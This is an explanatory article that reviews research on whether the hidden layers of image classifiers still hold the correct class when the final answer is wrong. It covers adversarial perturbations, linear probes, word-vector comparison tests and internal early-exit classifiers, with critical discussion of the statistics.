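# Do the hidden layers of an image classifier still hold the correct content when its answer is wrong?

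## What it means for a hidden layer to carry the correct content

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside those layers, called weights, using a large set of labelled photographs. The trained classifier usually works well on ordinary pictures, but it also fails, sometimes in odd ways.

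The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

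We can tell little from the wrong label alone about what happened in the twenty or so layers between the pixels and the label. The first few layers may have already lost the information that the image showed a panda. Or evidence of a panda may have survived almost to the end, where something else outweighed it. In that case, we might be able to detect the mistake from the hidden layers, or even correct it.

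### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer computes a new list from these numbers, and each later layer computes another from the previous layer's output. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The list that an inner layer k computes for one image is its hidden representation, written hₖ. In image networks, the activations mostly form feature maps, which are grids that show where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. The last block of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps, each 7 × 7.

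The network uses its last hidden representation to compute one raw score, or logit, for each class (z₁, z₂ and so on). The softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), turns these logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training scores only this final output, so it does not require layer 12, for example, to represent pandas at all.

### Two kinds of error

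Many ordinary misclassifications, meaning those on pictures that nobody has tampered with, are understandable. For *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), annotators looked at misclassified ImageNet photographs together with the feature that contributed most to the wrong answer. They judged that this feature was present in about 70% of the photographs, and 60% of the time they thought it matched the photograph better than the top feature of the correct class did. So a hidden layer that holds evidence for the wrong class may accurately represent what is in the photograph.

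An image's true class has to mean what the image shows, because dataset labels are sometimes wrong. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes 50 images from ImageNet's "tiger cat" class that fall into two clusters in a network's later layers, and one of the clusters consists of mislabelled tigers. Scoring hidden layers against dataset labels will therefore mark some correct layers as wrong.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to make the classifier err while people still see the same thing. The usual limit on its size is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8.

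How much a given ε affects an image depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That would visibly damage a photograph, but a digit stays legible because each of its pixels is essentially ink or no ink. We also can't assume that people still see the same thing in a perturbed image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) gives examples of perturbations, optimised against many models at once, that start to look meaningful to people too.

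The attack on the panda was an output attack, meaning that it optimised only against the network's final answer. It takes one step. Let J(x, y) be the training loss, which grows as the network's probability for the true class y falls. Differentiation shows in which direction each pixel value would have to move to raise J, and the attacker moves each of them by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

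*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) formulates a targeted attack as a search for the image x′ within the budget that minimises J(x′, t), where t is the class the attacker wants. Neither this objective nor the untargeted one includes a hidden layer, so any change to the inner activations is a side effect. Hidden-layer attacks, by contrast, optimise against the activations themselves.

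In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to trace how a perturbation led ResNet-101 to classify a photograph of a panda as a guenon monkey. Using a visualisation tool, an expert on adversarial attacks compared the units that mattered most for the perturbed panda, the original panda and a real guenon. An early feature map for black-and-white boundaries detected the outline of the panda's ear in the original but not in the perturbed version, and a later map for round black patches then failed to detect the ear at all. A map for animal eyes also became active at the top right corner of the perturbed picture. Both versions contain a dark strip between two lighter patches, and the false eye next to it was enough for later maps to detect a monkey's face.

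This account is vivid but weak evidence. One expert, from the team that helped Cao and colleagues design the tool, chose the picture and decided what each feature map detects. Cao and colleagues also counted automatically, over 100 classes, how often a perturbed image drifts steadily from its own class towards the wrong one through the last eight stages of the network. They compared each perturbed image with the five most similar images of the wrong class and found the pattern about 0.2 times per image on average. The criterion was strict, and they meant the count for comparing their way of picking out the units that matter with an earlier method, not for estimating how common the pattern is. Even if the panda story is right in every detail, it doesn't settle whether information about the ear vanished from the whole network or only from the feature map that detects ears.

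### Present, readable, used

The claim that a layer "still carries the panda" can mean three things. The information may be *present*, meaning that the activations depend in some way on what the picture shows. It may be *readable*, meaning that a simple procedure, called a readout, can extract it. Or it may be *used*, meaning that it affects the answer the network's later layers compute.

It takes very little for a layer to contain the correct content. A person who looks at the perturbed picture sees a panda, so the perturbed pixels contain the panda. If someone could reconstruct the picture from a layer, that layer contains the panda too, because they could look at the reconstruction and see it.

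The reconstruction argument is strong for early layers and weaker for late ones, although what a late layer discards might well be the texture of the bamboo and not the panda. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine ImageNet networks. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the share of variance recovered fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the networks. The last such layer gave 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0. Where a layer compresses its input, these figures are lower bounds, because larger decoders recover more. They were measured on ordinary photographs, and they describe recovery of each layer's immediate input rather than the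 original picture.

A layer can contain enough information to identify the correct class even when the picture can't be reconstructed well from its activations. For a test set of 50,000 pictures, a long enough lookup table from activations to true classes would be right every time, unless two pictures of different true classes produced exactly the same activations. This also applies to the logits, and to the pictures that the network gets wrong. Almost every layer therefore contains this information on almost every error, so its presence can't be used to distinguish one layer from another.

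Information theory does at least give presence a direction. The mutual information I(Y; hₖ) measures how much the activations of layer k reduce one's uncertainty about the true class Y. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Y; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; hₖ)

A layer can lose information about the class but can't add any, so by this measure no hidden layer holds more information about whether the image shows a panda than the raw pixels do. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, shortcut connections carry activations around some layers, so k has to count whole blocks.

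In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) report measurements that seem to show the opposite. They attached a linear probe to each block of a trained ResNet-50. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations of one layer. It computes softmax(W hₖ + b), where hₖ is the layer's activations and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, so the probe cannot alter the network. On ImageNet validation images, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.87 after four blocks, 0.51 after thirteen and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. Except for one tiny reversal, a probe could read the class at least as well after each block as after the one before.

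The two results are compatible because a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of a layer's values, so it can miss information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file's raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone in the savannah. Deep layers discard some information and rearrange the rest so that a weighted sum can separate the classes.

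The exact figures deserve some caution. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each feature map into a single number, so the probe gets three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the probe having more numbers to use. The figures are also averages over all validation images, so they don't show how well the probes do on the images that the network gets wrong.

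### Information relative to a reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the lion into a definition. Fix a family V of permitted readouts, for example all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y | h) be the lowest average surprise, −log of the probability given to the correct class, that any readout in V can achieve when it sees the activations h. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can achieve without seeing them. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

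I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. The clearest example Xu and colleagues give is decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, since someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other, but a reader with realistic computing power gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. In their terms, a network that maps pixels to features does something similar.

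For wrong answers, the individual image is more interesting than the average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also sets out a measure for single cases, pointwise V-information, which compares the log-probability that the best readout gives the correct class with and without the activations. With 1,000 equally common classes, a readout without the activations gives "panda" a probability of one in a thousand. A probe that reads a layer and gives "panda" 50% has gained about 9 bits, and one that gives it one in a million has lost about 10. The average over the data used to fit the readout cannot be negative, but the value for one image can, and one would expect this to happen with a perturbed image. A negative value means that the probe would have given the correct class a higher probability without the layer, though a lookup table could still recover the class from the activations.

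### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can succeed even on a layer that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small MNIST network before any training, when all its weights were random, and the probe error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, accordingly recommends baselines, including a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. Linear probes tend to do badly on such tasks, while more powerful probes often do well. That is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they miss whatever the layer encodes nonlinearly.

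The main weakness of a probe, which no baseline removes, is that it can't show whether the network itself uses the content. The experimenter trains the probe separately, after the network is finished, so its success shows only that the content can be read from the layer. To test whether the network uses that content, one has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) ran probes at every layer of a network and, in the same network, transplanted activations from one image's run into another's. The network was a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten. This type of classifier cuts the image into square patches, keeps a separate list of activations for each, and takes its answer from one additional list, the class token.

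In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count from the same patches much less accurately, yet transplanting them could change the answer from 1 to 2. Probes could read the count from the class token by the middle layers, but the token only influenced the answer in the last ones. This was a toy task with 100 synthetic images per count, and the network made no mistakes on it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about misclassified photographs. It does show that probes can read information well in layers where an image classifier doesn't use it, and poorly in layers where it does.

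In language models, the features a probe uses seem to overlap partly with those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this by removing groups of internal features from Gemma-2-9B, using a probe that reads truthfulness. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with about 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

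When a network answers wrongly, it is hard to say whether it used the correct content. If it labels a panda "gibbon", any panda content in its hidden layers may have raised the panda logit but left it below the gibbon logit, or later layers may not have used that content at all. A probe on a middle layer could give the same reading in both cases.

### A question that experiments can answer

So the question of whether the hidden layers still hold the correct content has no single answer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about what a network represents linearly is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the feature, the data, and whether the feature is merely readable or also used. A few of these choices matter more than usual when the feature is the true class and the data are the network's own errors.

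Whether a hidden layer appears to hold the correct content depends partly on the readout, meaning both its form (a linear probe, say, or an internal classifier that lets the network answer early) and the images it was trained on. A probe trained on ordinary photographs may fail on a perturbed photograph of a panda because the layer no longer holds the panda information, or because the attack has moved that information to a part of the representation the probe doesn't use. Training the probe on perturbed images creates a different problem. If an attack regularly makes the classifier label pandas as gibbons, the probe can learn to output "panda" whenever the layer contains traces of a faked gibbon, without using any panda information.

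The layer matters because information about the true class cannot increase with depth, but on ordinary images it tends to become easier to read. The best layer for finding the true class of a misclassified image could therefore be anywhere between the first and the last. The kind of error also matters, because an untouched photograph may really contain evidence for the wrong class, whereas in a perturbed image the attacker added most of that evidence.

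The attacker's knowledge of the readout also matters. An output attack targets only the final answer and changes the inner layers incidentally, so a readout may well recover the true class from them. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with full knowledge of the readout, can optimise against both the readout and the final answer.

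## Comparing hidden layers with word meanings

Doubts about trained probes are one reason to look for a readout that needs no training. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe (2018), in *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information*, compared the hidden layers of image classifiers with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture how people use words in text. For photographs that a classifier got wrong, they checked whether its hidden layers resembled the meaning of the true class or of the predicted class.

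Word vectors come from programs that process large amounts of text and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. "Cat" ends up near "dog" and far from "stove". Dharmaretnam and Fyshe mostly used Skip-gram vectors, which have 300 numbers per word and come from a model trained to predict neighbouring words in Google News articles. That model never processed a picture, so any agreement between its vectors and an image classifier has to come from the concepts themselves.

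### The 2 vs. 2 test

A hidden layer can have millions of activations, so one cannot directly correlate it with a list of 300 numbers. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe instead described each concept by how similar it is to other concepts, a method they borrowed from research on brain recordings. Stoves are more like washing machines than like lions, and this should hold whether one compares the words or the pictures.

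They took the 166 ImageNet classes whose names appeared in all four sets of word vectors they tried, and five photographs of each. They ran the photographs through VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, three networks trained to classify ImageNet. For each layer, they computed the correlation between the activations for every pair of concepts. (A correlation is 1 if two lists rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one rises where the other falls.) This gives a 166-by-166 table for each layer, and the word vectors give another table of the same size.

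The 2 vs. 2 test takes two concepts, a and b. Let wₐ be the row for a in the word table, without the columns for a and b themselves, and let iₐ be the same row in the image table. The test passes if matching the rows correctly gives a higher total correlation than swapping them:

corr(wₐ, iₐ) + corr(w_b, i_b) > corr(wₐ, i_b) + corr(w_b, iₐ)

A layer unrelated to word meaning would pass half the time. The 166 concepts form 13,695 pairs, and Dharmaretnam and Fyshe tested every pair on each of five sets of photographs and averaged the results.

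Accuracy generally rose with depth. It peaked at 0.94 in the final layer of VGG-16, at 0.93 in the final layer of ResNet-50, and at 0.90 in Mixed9, a layer somewhat before the end of Inception-v3. These figures are high, but the task is much easier than classification because it only requires matching two pictures with two words, and most random pairs of concepts have little in common.

Even the first layer of VGG-16 was above chance (p < 0.001). *A Study of Semantics Across Different Representations of Language* (Dharmaretnam, 2018), a master's thesis that repeats the work with 553 concepts, reports accuracy of about 0.65 in the first block of VGG-16, and places the first layer 7 to 10 points above the raw pixels. A layer that detects edges and patches of colour is unlikely to represent what a stove is. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe suggest that simple features can already separate some pairs because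 man-made objects tend to have straight lines and natural ones curves.

The evidence from the early layers is also very weak. At the first layer, the correlation for correctly matched rows was only slightly higher than for swapped ones. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe plot both correlations in their supplement, and the matched one grows through the layers of VGG-16 while the swapped one barely changes. Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of this gap, because a comparison counts as correct whether the matched correlation is higher by a little or a lot.

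One control suggests that hidden layers agree with word meanings only if the training labels match what the pictures show. In *Words as a window*, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021) trained a network called FractalNet on small photographs after shuffling all the labels at random. It memorised the training pictures with 99.9% accuracy, but its 2 vs. 2 accuracy stayed low.

A layer with a low score may still hold the content, though. In the thesis's results for Inception-v3, accuracy dips between Mixed9 and the next layer, Mixed10, then rises again after a step that averages each feature map into one number. The averaging step can't have added information about the class, so Mixed10 must have held the content in a form that the test handled badly. A likely reason is that the test compares layers activation by activation, including their positions, which averaging removes. Before averaging,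 a dog on the left of one picture and a dog on the right of another may count as quite different.

### The 1 vs. 2 test, worked by hand

To study wrong answers, Dharmaretnam and Fyshe needed a version of the test for a single image. In the 1 vs. 2 test, the experimenter correlates the image's activations at one layer with those of a set of correctly classified reference images. This gives a list, i. The word vectors for the true class and the predicted class give two more lists, containing their correlations with the reference words. The test passes if

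corr(i, w_true) > corr(i, w_predicted)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as "sofa", and there are only four reference concepts. The example below applies the real calculation to invented numbers.

| | dog | lion | chair | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image, at one hidden layer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| the word "cat" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| the word "sofa" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

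The correlation between two rows is based on how far each value is from its row's mean. It equals the sum of the products of matching differences, divided by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squared differences. The image row has a mean of 0.4, so its differences are (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2). The cat row also has a mean of 0.4, and its differences are (0.3, 0.2, −0.2, −0.3). The products add up to 0.16 and the sums of squares are 0.10 and 0.26, so the correlation is 0.16 / √0.026 ≈ 0.99. The sofa row has a mean of 0.45 and differences of (−0.25, −0.35, 0.35, 0.25), so its correlation with the image row is −0.17 / √0.037 ≈ −0.88. The layer resembles "cat" more than "sofa", so the test passes.

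Small changes to the numbers reveal three weaknesses in the test. First, a pass doesn't show that the layer contains much evidence for the true class. If the image row becomes (0.42, 0.41, 0.39, 0.38), the image is barely more similar to the animals than to the furniture. The correlations are still exactly 0.99 and −0.88, because a correlation depends only on the pattern of the differences, not their size.

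Suppose the wrong answer was "tiger" instead of "sofa", with a row of (0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1). Its correlation with the original image row is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for "cat". The test still passes, but the gap is 0.18 instead of 1.87, and a little noise in the activations could reverse the result. The more similar the two classes are, the closer the test's accuracy gets to chance.

The test also compares only two classes. The original image row would fit "horse" or "rabbit" about as well as "cat", and each would fit better than "sofa". The layer could therefore pass by containing only something animal-like. The experimenter also has to supply the true class. Someone trying to correct the classifier's mistake wouldn't know it and would have to pick it out of a thousand classes.

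### Thirty-six mistakes by VGG-16

Dharmaretnam and Fyshe applied the test to one set of 166 photographs. VGG-16 misclassified 36 of them as a class for which the researchers had a word vector. At two layers, the first convolutional layers of the fourth and fifth blocks, the activations were on average closer to the true class than to the predicted one (p = 0.048). At the last fully connected layer, near the network's output, the difference had disappeared. They concluded that, for at least some of these photographs, the hidden layers hold the information needed for the correct answer and the classification layer doesn't use it. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the correct class "can be recovered" in intermediate layers.

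Thirty-six photographs is a small sample for this conclusion. If each photograph had a 50% chance of passing the test, the standard error of the accuracy would be √(0.25/36), or about 8 percentage points. The chance of 23 or more passes would be 6.6%, and the chance of 24 or more would be 3.3%. A p-value of 0.048 therefore corresponds to roughly 23 or 24 passes, compared with 18 expected by chance. Even at the two best layers, about a third of the photographs would have looked more like the wrong class.

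Testing many layers also raises the chance of a false positive. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and two large fully connected ones before its final classification layer. Fifteen independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance 54% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because neighbouring layers are not independent, but the paper mentions no correction for multiple testing.

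The thesis does correct for multiple tests. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the k-th of m only if it is at most (k/m) × 0.05. If the two results at 0.048 were the smallest of fifteen, they would need to be below 0.0067 to pass. At 0.048, they would pass only if Dharmaretnam and Fyshe had tested no more than two layers.

The pattern across layers is also odd. VGG-16 has no shortcut connections, so any information about the image that reaches the fifth block must pass through the second and third layers of the fourth block, yet Dharmaretnam and Fyshe found no significant effect in either layer. The information can't have disappeared and come back, so either the test detects it better in some layers than in others, or the two significant results were partly due to chance.

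The thesis comes closest to a replication, although it is from the same group and appeared at almost the same time. Dharmaretnam ran the 1 vs. 2 test on mistakes among 553 concepts, using 100 correctly classified images for reference. After the correction, VGG-16 had significant results in its third and fourth blocks and in its fully connected layers. The fourth-block result agrees with the paper, but the fully connected results are harder to reconcile with it, because the paper reports that the difference had disappeared by the last fully connected layer. The thesis's results suggest that the correct content may survive until shortly before the network's answer.

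Dharmaretnam found no significant layer in ResNet-50 or Inception-v3, and concluded that the information needed for the correct answer doesn't exist anywhere in those two networks. That can't be right as stated, because a non-significant test shows only that this readout failed to find the true class. The Mixed10 result shows that the readout can miss content that is there.

### How bad was the mistake?

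Dharmaretnam's own explanation for the difference between the networks is more convincing. He suggests that VGG-16 makes worse mistakes, which are easier for the test to tell apart. Dharmaretnam and colleagues later measured how bad the mistakes were by computing the cosine similarity between the word vectors of the true and predicted classes. This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when the words are unrelated, so a lower value indicates a worse mistake. It averaged 0.22 for VGG-16, 0.27 for Inception-v3 and 0.29 for ResNet-50.

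The mistakes range from mild to severe. One network labelled a catamaran as a trimaran, while VGG-16 labelled a swing as a prison, two words with a similarity of only 0.02. As the cat, tiger and sofa example shows, a network that mostly confuses boats with similar boats will score around 50% on the 1 vs. 2 test, however much information its layers hold about the true class. Inception-v3 is also the most accurate of the three networks, so it supplies fewer mistakes to test.

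The similarity between words isn't always a good guide to how wrong an answer is. One photograph, labelled "washer", shows both a washing machine and a cat. The network answered "tabby", and both classes were in its top five. By the word-vector measure, this is a serious mistake, because cats and washing machines are rarely mentioned together. Another photograph, labelled "wheelbarrow", shows both a wheelbarrow and a shovel. A network answered "shovel", with "wheelbarrow" also in its top five.

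Dharmaretnam and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers held signals for both objects in these cases. If so, we can't use the 1 vs. 2 test to determine whether the network lost the true class before it answered. A layer that represented both the washing machine and the cat perfectly would pass or fail depending on which object dominated the activations. The network hasn't really misperceived anything in these cases, and photographs with several objects are a common source of such "mistakes" in ImageNet.

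### Perturbed images

Adversarial images avoid much of this problem because the experimenter chooses both the photograph and the wrong answer. Dharmaretnam and colleagues took photographs of 100 source concepts and picked six target classes for each. The targets ranged from the class whose word vector was most similar to the source's to the class whose vector was least similar, with four spaced evenly in between. They attacked Inception-v3 with the Momentum Iterative Method, an output attack that changes the pixels in many small steps, each combining the current best direction with the directions of earlier steps. The network answered with the target class in 596 of the 600 attempts, and the researchers discarded the other four.

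The study compared each perturbed image with 100 unaltered, correctly classified reference images, none of which showed the source or target class, and corrected for testing many layers. In the early layers, on average, more than 50% of the perturbed images resembled the true class more than the target class. By the late layers, this share had fallen below 50%, so most images resembled the target more. For very dissimilar targets, the true class remained the closer match until quite late in the network.

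This is better evidence than the 36 photographs. Each grade of similarity has about 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points at chance, and the five less similar grades showed much the same pattern. However, the 596 images come from only 100 source concepts, so they are not all independent.

For the most similar target, accuracy stayed near 50% through most of the network, even though the network classified every one of these images as the target. The test did not reliably detect either class when the two were alike, so a score near 50% is a poor guide to whether the layers held one class, the other, or a mix of both.

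The drop in late layers is also partly a result of the design. Dharmaretnam and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so the network had to favour the target somewhere near the output. How late this happened is more interesting. They infer that the attack works mainly on the later layers, probably through small disturbances that accumulate from layer to layer.

That may be true, but testing it directly would require 1 vs. 2 scores for the same photographs before the attack. They instead compare the results with the 2 vs. 2 scores for ordinary images, which rise with depth. Suppose an early layer scores 65% on the perturbed images. The attack would have removed much of the readable evidence there if the layer scored 90% on the originals, but little if it also scored 65% on them.

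A score below 50% also doesn't mean that information about the true class has been lost. A layer with clear evidence of a panda and slightly clearer evidence of a gibbon would fail the test, just as a layer with no evidence of the panda would.

### How large was the perturbation?

Dharmaretnam and colleagues give their perturbation budget as ε = 0.3 but don't state the scale of the pixel values, so the perturbation could be far too small to see or large enough to cover a photograph in visible noise.

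They ran the attack with the CleverHans software library. In the documentation for a slightly later version than theirs, the default budget for this attack is 0.3, and the attack applies it to whatever numbers the network takes as input. Their names for the layers of Inception-v3 come from Keras, a library that supplies ready-made networks. Keras scales the pixels for Inception-v3 to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a change of 0.3 is 15% of the full range, or about 38/255, which is 4.8 times the common budget of 8/255.

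The article describes the pixels only as "mean normalized", which leaves two other possibilities. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the budget would be about 77/255, nearly ten times 8/255. If they were prepared as Keras does for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, by subtracting an average colour and keeping the 0 to 255 scale, the budget would be 0.3/255, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. However, an appendix describes the changes as minor but "visually detectable", which rules out the second possibility. The budget was therefore almost certainly 38/255 or more.

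Other libraries use much smaller defaults for the same attack. Torchattacks allows 8/255 and ARES 4/255.

The large perturbation budget makes the result for early layers somewhat more impressive, because they still resembled the true class after a much bigger disturbance than usual. According to the appendix, a person can still clearly see the true content of the pictures, so they still count as adversarial. But the depth at which the layers switch from resembling the true class to resembling the target class may depend on the budget. With a perturbation of 8/255, the attacker can change each picture less, so the switch could come later or look less complete.

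Dharmaretnam and colleagues hoped that the pattern could help to catch attacks. A defence could track how closely each layer matches the word vector of the predicted class and look for unusual changes from layer to layer. They thought this might be hard to evade because the word vectors come from outside the classifier. But anyone can download the word vectors, so an attacker who knew about the defence could push the hidden layers towards the word vector of the target class. They propose this stronger attack themselves, but tested neither it nor the defence.

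### Later comparisons of vision and language

Researchers have since compared vision and language models on a much larger scale, mostly to answer other questions. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well the layers of vision models match those of large language models, including on manipulated images. One of the vision models, DINOv2, learns from images without labels and doesn't output a class, so there is no wrong label to compare with its hidden layers.

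Some newer work affects how to interpret the earlier results. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that a network's depth and width can distort measures of similarity between representations, so these measures need suitable baselines. It also finds that vision and language models match each other much less closely than two models of the same kind do. Word vectors may therefore be a limited readout. If a layer matches other vision models better than it matches any language model, some of its information about a panda may have no counterpart in text.

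*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) does little to support the weak early-layer results. The study took the representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images, and searched for an image whose representation matched it. Already at layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the intended animals, activities or seasons. But Gemma 3 passes every picture through a separate image encoder before it reaches the language layers, so its layer 1 works on images that have already been processed, while the first layer of VGG-16 works directly on pixels.

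*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does use perturbed images. For each layer, it searches for the perturbation that makes that layer's activations differ most from those of the original image, then tracks the effect through the rest of the model. This hidden-layer attack has no target class. The study scores it by how much the model's written answer changes and doesn't compare the layers with the meanings of a true and a wrong class. No later study seems to have repeated the 1 vs. 2 test on a classifier's mistakes, with or without an attacker.

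## Predictions from inner layers on ordinary misclassified images

An internal classifier is a small classifier attached to an inner layer. Unlike the 1 vs. 2 test, it has to pick one class from the whole list, as the network does. If it picks the true class for a photograph the network then gets wrong, that is more direct evidence that the layer held the correct content. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) measured how often this happens on ordinary, unaltered images.

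### Attaching classifiers to a finished network

Kaya and colleagues used four networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, MobileNet and a Wide ResNet) and three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Each collection has 10,000 test images.

They gave each network six internal classifiers, placed after about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of its computation on an image. Each classifier shrinks every feature map to at most 4 × 4 values, using a learned mix of averaging and taking the maximum, and then computes a weighted sum of those values for each class. These classifiers are similar to Alain and Bengio's linear probes, but Alain and Bengio averaged each map into a single number, while 4 × 4 values preserve roughly where in the image a pattern occurred.

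These internal classifiers can be trained on a finished, frozen network, which leaves the network's own answers unchanged, or together with the network from scratch. Joint training makes them more accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, the accuracy of the best one in ResNet-56 rises from 50.1% to 54.1%. But joint training also produces a different network, whose inner layers were trained to be readable, so only the frozen version can show what an ordinary network's layers hold.

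### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues call it overthinking when an internal classifier is already right. The overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also right, because the network could have stopped earlier, and destructive if the final answer is wrong. Destructive overthinking means that ŷᵢ = y ≠ ŷ_final for at least one i, where ŷᵢ is the prediction of internal classifier i, y is the true class, and ŷ_final is the network's final prediction.

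The paper's main case study is a frozen VGG-16 that classifies 59% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly. The first of its six internal classifiers is right on 24% of the images. The next five, in order, are the first to be right on a further 15, 14, 6, 8 and 4%. The network gets another 4% right only in its final answer, and it gets the remaining 25% wrong at every internal classifier and in the final answer.

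VGG-16 misclassifies 41% of the test images. On 39% of these errors, or 16% of the test set, at least one internal classifier gave the correct answer. The correct answer first appears at all six depths (3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1% of the test set), with no obvious peak. These figures don't show the depth at which it disappears.

For the other networks, Kaya and colleagues report destructive overthinking only by dataset. If those figures are averages over the four networks, one can calculate what share of the errors they represent.

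| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Average accuracy of the four networks | 92.5% | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| Images with a correct internal prediction and a wrong final one | 4% | 13% | 14% |
| The same, as a share of all errors | 53% | 43% | 33% |
| Share expected from six random guesses | 47% | 6% | 3% |

Kaya and colleagues report that inner layers predict the correct class in up to 50% of a network's misclassifications. This makes it seem that networks often compute the right answer and that later layers then change it.

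### Six chances to be right

The last row of the table calls for caution because it has the highest share of errors, but blind guessing would do nearly as well on that dataset. If m classifiers each guess independently among k classes, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m. With six classifiers and ten classes, that is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With six classifiers and 1,000 classes, it is only 0.6%. The results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are far above chance, so guessing can't explain them.

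Internal classifiers can be right by luck even though they don't guess blindly. Suppose the information in every layer is enough to identify a picture as a cat or a dog, but not to tell which, and each of six internal classifiers independently picks one at random. At least one will be right 98% of the time. With five candidates, the figure is 74%. Real internal classifiers read layers of the same network and tend to agree, so luck contributes less than this. Still, at least one could be right on most misclassified images even if no layer can tell the cat from the dog.

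The count also omits the wrong answers that later layers correct. A fair test has to include these as well as the correct answers that later layers spoil. The simplest such test picks one internal classifier in advance and compares its accuracy with that of the final answer. On Tiny ImageNet, the sixth internal classifier scores 50.1% in ResNet-56, against 53.9% for the final answer. In the Wide ResNet it scores 54.6% against 60.3%, and in MobileNet 58.3% against 59.3%. In these three networks, the final answer corrects more errors than it introduces, relative to the sixth classifier. In VGG-16 the sixth classifier does better, at 59.3% against 58.6%, a difference of about 70 images out of 10,000. Part of the final answer's advantage in the other three networks may come from training, since the frozen layers were trained for the final classifier and not the internal ones.

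A few images make destructive overthinking seem more plausible. Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first internal classifier in VGG-16 got right, including one of a banana that the network labelled as ice cream. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most influence a prediction, and found that the first internal classifier relied on the banana's overall shape, while the final classifier relied on details such as its exposed top.

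One internal classifier was right on 46 of the roughly 2,500 images that the other five and the final classifier all got wrong. Random guessing among 200 classes would get about 13 right, so 46 is more than chance would produce, but it is still under 2% of those images. The published examples are a selection from the 46.

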